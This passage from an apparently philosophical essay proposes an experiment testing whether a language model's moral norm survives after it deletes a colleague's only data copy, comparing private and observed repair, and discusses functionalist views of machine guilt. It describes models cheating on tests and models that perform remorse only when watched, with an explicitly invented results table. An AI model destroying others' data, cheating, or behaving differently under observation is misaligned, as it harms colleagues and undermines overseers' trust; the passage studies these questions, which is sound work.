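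Ozer and Nti's added sentence is a much weaker case of recovery. It eliminated cheating without any training, which could mean that the models already had a rule against cheating but were not applying it. The result fits equally well with the models obeying clearer instructions, and no one had taught them to cheat.

Researchers could use a recovery test to find out whether an overridden norm persists, which is almost impossible to settle in people. John Smail's pain over My Lai grew with time, but nobody can compare him with an otherwise identical man who went to Vietnam without a norm against killing civilians. Researchers could make that comparison with models, though training one from the beginning without the norm would be expensive.

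### An experiment

An experiment on the after-effect should use a clear violation, a real loss and a setting unlike that of any famous study. Suppose a model works as an office assistant in a simulated company. Its disk is full, and it can make room for its report by deleting a colleague's only copy of some research data. Beforehand, the researchers ask separate copies of the model whether deleting the data would be wrong. This tests the machine version of premise 4, that the agent accepted the norm when it acted.

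In the induced condition, a manager orders the model to delete a colleague's data. In the free condition, nobody mentions the data, and the model can either delete it or spend longer compressing its own files. The researchers follow up only the sessions in which the model deletes the data.

The model then receives a second task that needs 90 actions, and has 100 left. While working on it, the model finds logs from which it could rebuild the lost data in 30 actions. Doing so would leave it with 70, too few to finish the task. In the private condition, a notice says that nobody will review the rest of the session. In the observed condition, the notice says that the manager and the colleague will read everything.

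Researchers can copy a session just after the deletion and continue one copy in private and the other under observation, so the private and observed groups have identical histories. The free and induced groups are harder to compare, because a model that deletes the data without an order may have a weaker norm to begin with, or may have been less aware of whose data it was.

Some models may fix whatever they find broken, so the test should also include sessions in which another program deleted the data. These sessions would show how often a model repairs damage it didn't cause. The table gives invented figures for the share of sessions in which the model rebuilds the data.

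| Condition | Persistence | Erosion | Mere performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, private | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Free, observed | 65% | 25% | 70% |
| Induced, private | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Induced, observed | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| Another program did it, private | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the norm persists, the model should repair its own damage more often than another program's, even in private. It may do so less often after an order, since it can reasonably assign part of the responsibility to the manager, as Caspar's participants did with the experimenter. With 200 sessions in each condition, a gap as large as 60% versus 45% would arise by chance about once in 400 tries. If the norm has eroded, the model should repair its own damage about as often as another program's, with little difference when someone is watching. A model that only performs remorse should behave much like the eroded one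 in private, but repair its own damage the most often of the three when someone is watching.

A third task would offer the same temptation without any order. A model whose norm persists should usually resist it, a model whose norm has eroded should delete the data again, and a performer should resist mainly when observed. The researchers would then ask the model to judge a stranger who had deleted a colleague's data to save time. If the model judged the stranger more leniently than the separate copies had beforehand, that would be further evidence of erosion. This question matters less than the repair, because a performer might condemn the stranger as firmly as a model with an intact norm.

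The privacy notice is the weakest part of the design. A model may not believe it, or may take it as a sign that someone is testing its honesty. In Ozer and Nti's study, telling models that a human auditor would review every file change had no significant effect on cheating after correction for the number of tests. Equal rates of repair in private and in public could therefore mean that the model has internalised the norm or ignores such notices. The researchers would first have to show that the notice changes something, such as how often the model apologises.

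Any erosion found within a single session would also be temporary, because the model's training would be unchanged. To study lasting guilt, the researchers would have to start a new session, give the model its own notes from the old one, and see whether it still abandoned its task in order to restore the data. Giving the same notes to a model trained without the norm would show how much of the repair came from the notes.

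### Whether guilt needs feeling

On one view, even a model that passed all these tests would not be guilty in the way a veteran is, because guilt is a painful feeling and the experiment does not measure feeling. A man might return stolen money because he accepts that stealing is wrong, and feel nothing as he does so. He would have kept his norm, but we would not say that he was suffering from guilt.

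Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it does. Guilt arises when someone judges that they have broken their own standard. It keeps bringing their attention back to the act, makes them willing to make sacrifices to repair the damage, and makes them less likely to do it again. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role has guilt, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Functionalists can add that we never observe another person's feelings directly, so we already rely on these causes and effects to judge whether someone is sorry.

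An obvious objection is that simple machines could meet the description. A bank's software may detect a wrongful charge, refund it, add compensation and block similar charges in future, and nobody thinks the software feels guilty. A functionalist can reply that the software's role is too limited. It doesn't weigh the refund against other goals, and it can't recognise a kind of wrong that its programmers did not foresee. That is a fair reply, but functionalists still have to say how much the role must include.

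Present models may not have a counterpart of lasting guilt in a demanding sense. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) assesses Sofroniew and colleagues' claim that Claude has "functional emotions" by comparing them with what emotions do in living things. It finds that Claude's emotion representations alter its output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way an animal's emotions do. Sofroniew and colleagues might reply that a system that can look back at any earlier passage has less need of a lasting state. That seems right for memory, but being able to look back at a past wrong does not make it hard to ignore. Guilt in people intrudes when they would prefer to think about something else, and a model that looked back at its violation only when the next sentence required it would lack this intrusion.

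The disagreement has little bearing on whether a norm persisted. If a model still judges its act wrong, gives up its own task to undo the damage when it believes nobody is watching, and refuses the next time, the norm has persisted even if the model feels nothing. Whether it feels guilt matters more for deciding what people may do to it. Diana Baumrind objected to the distress that Milgram caused his participants. If models could feel guilt, the same objection would apply to an experiment that leads hundreds of copies to do what they judge to be wrong.
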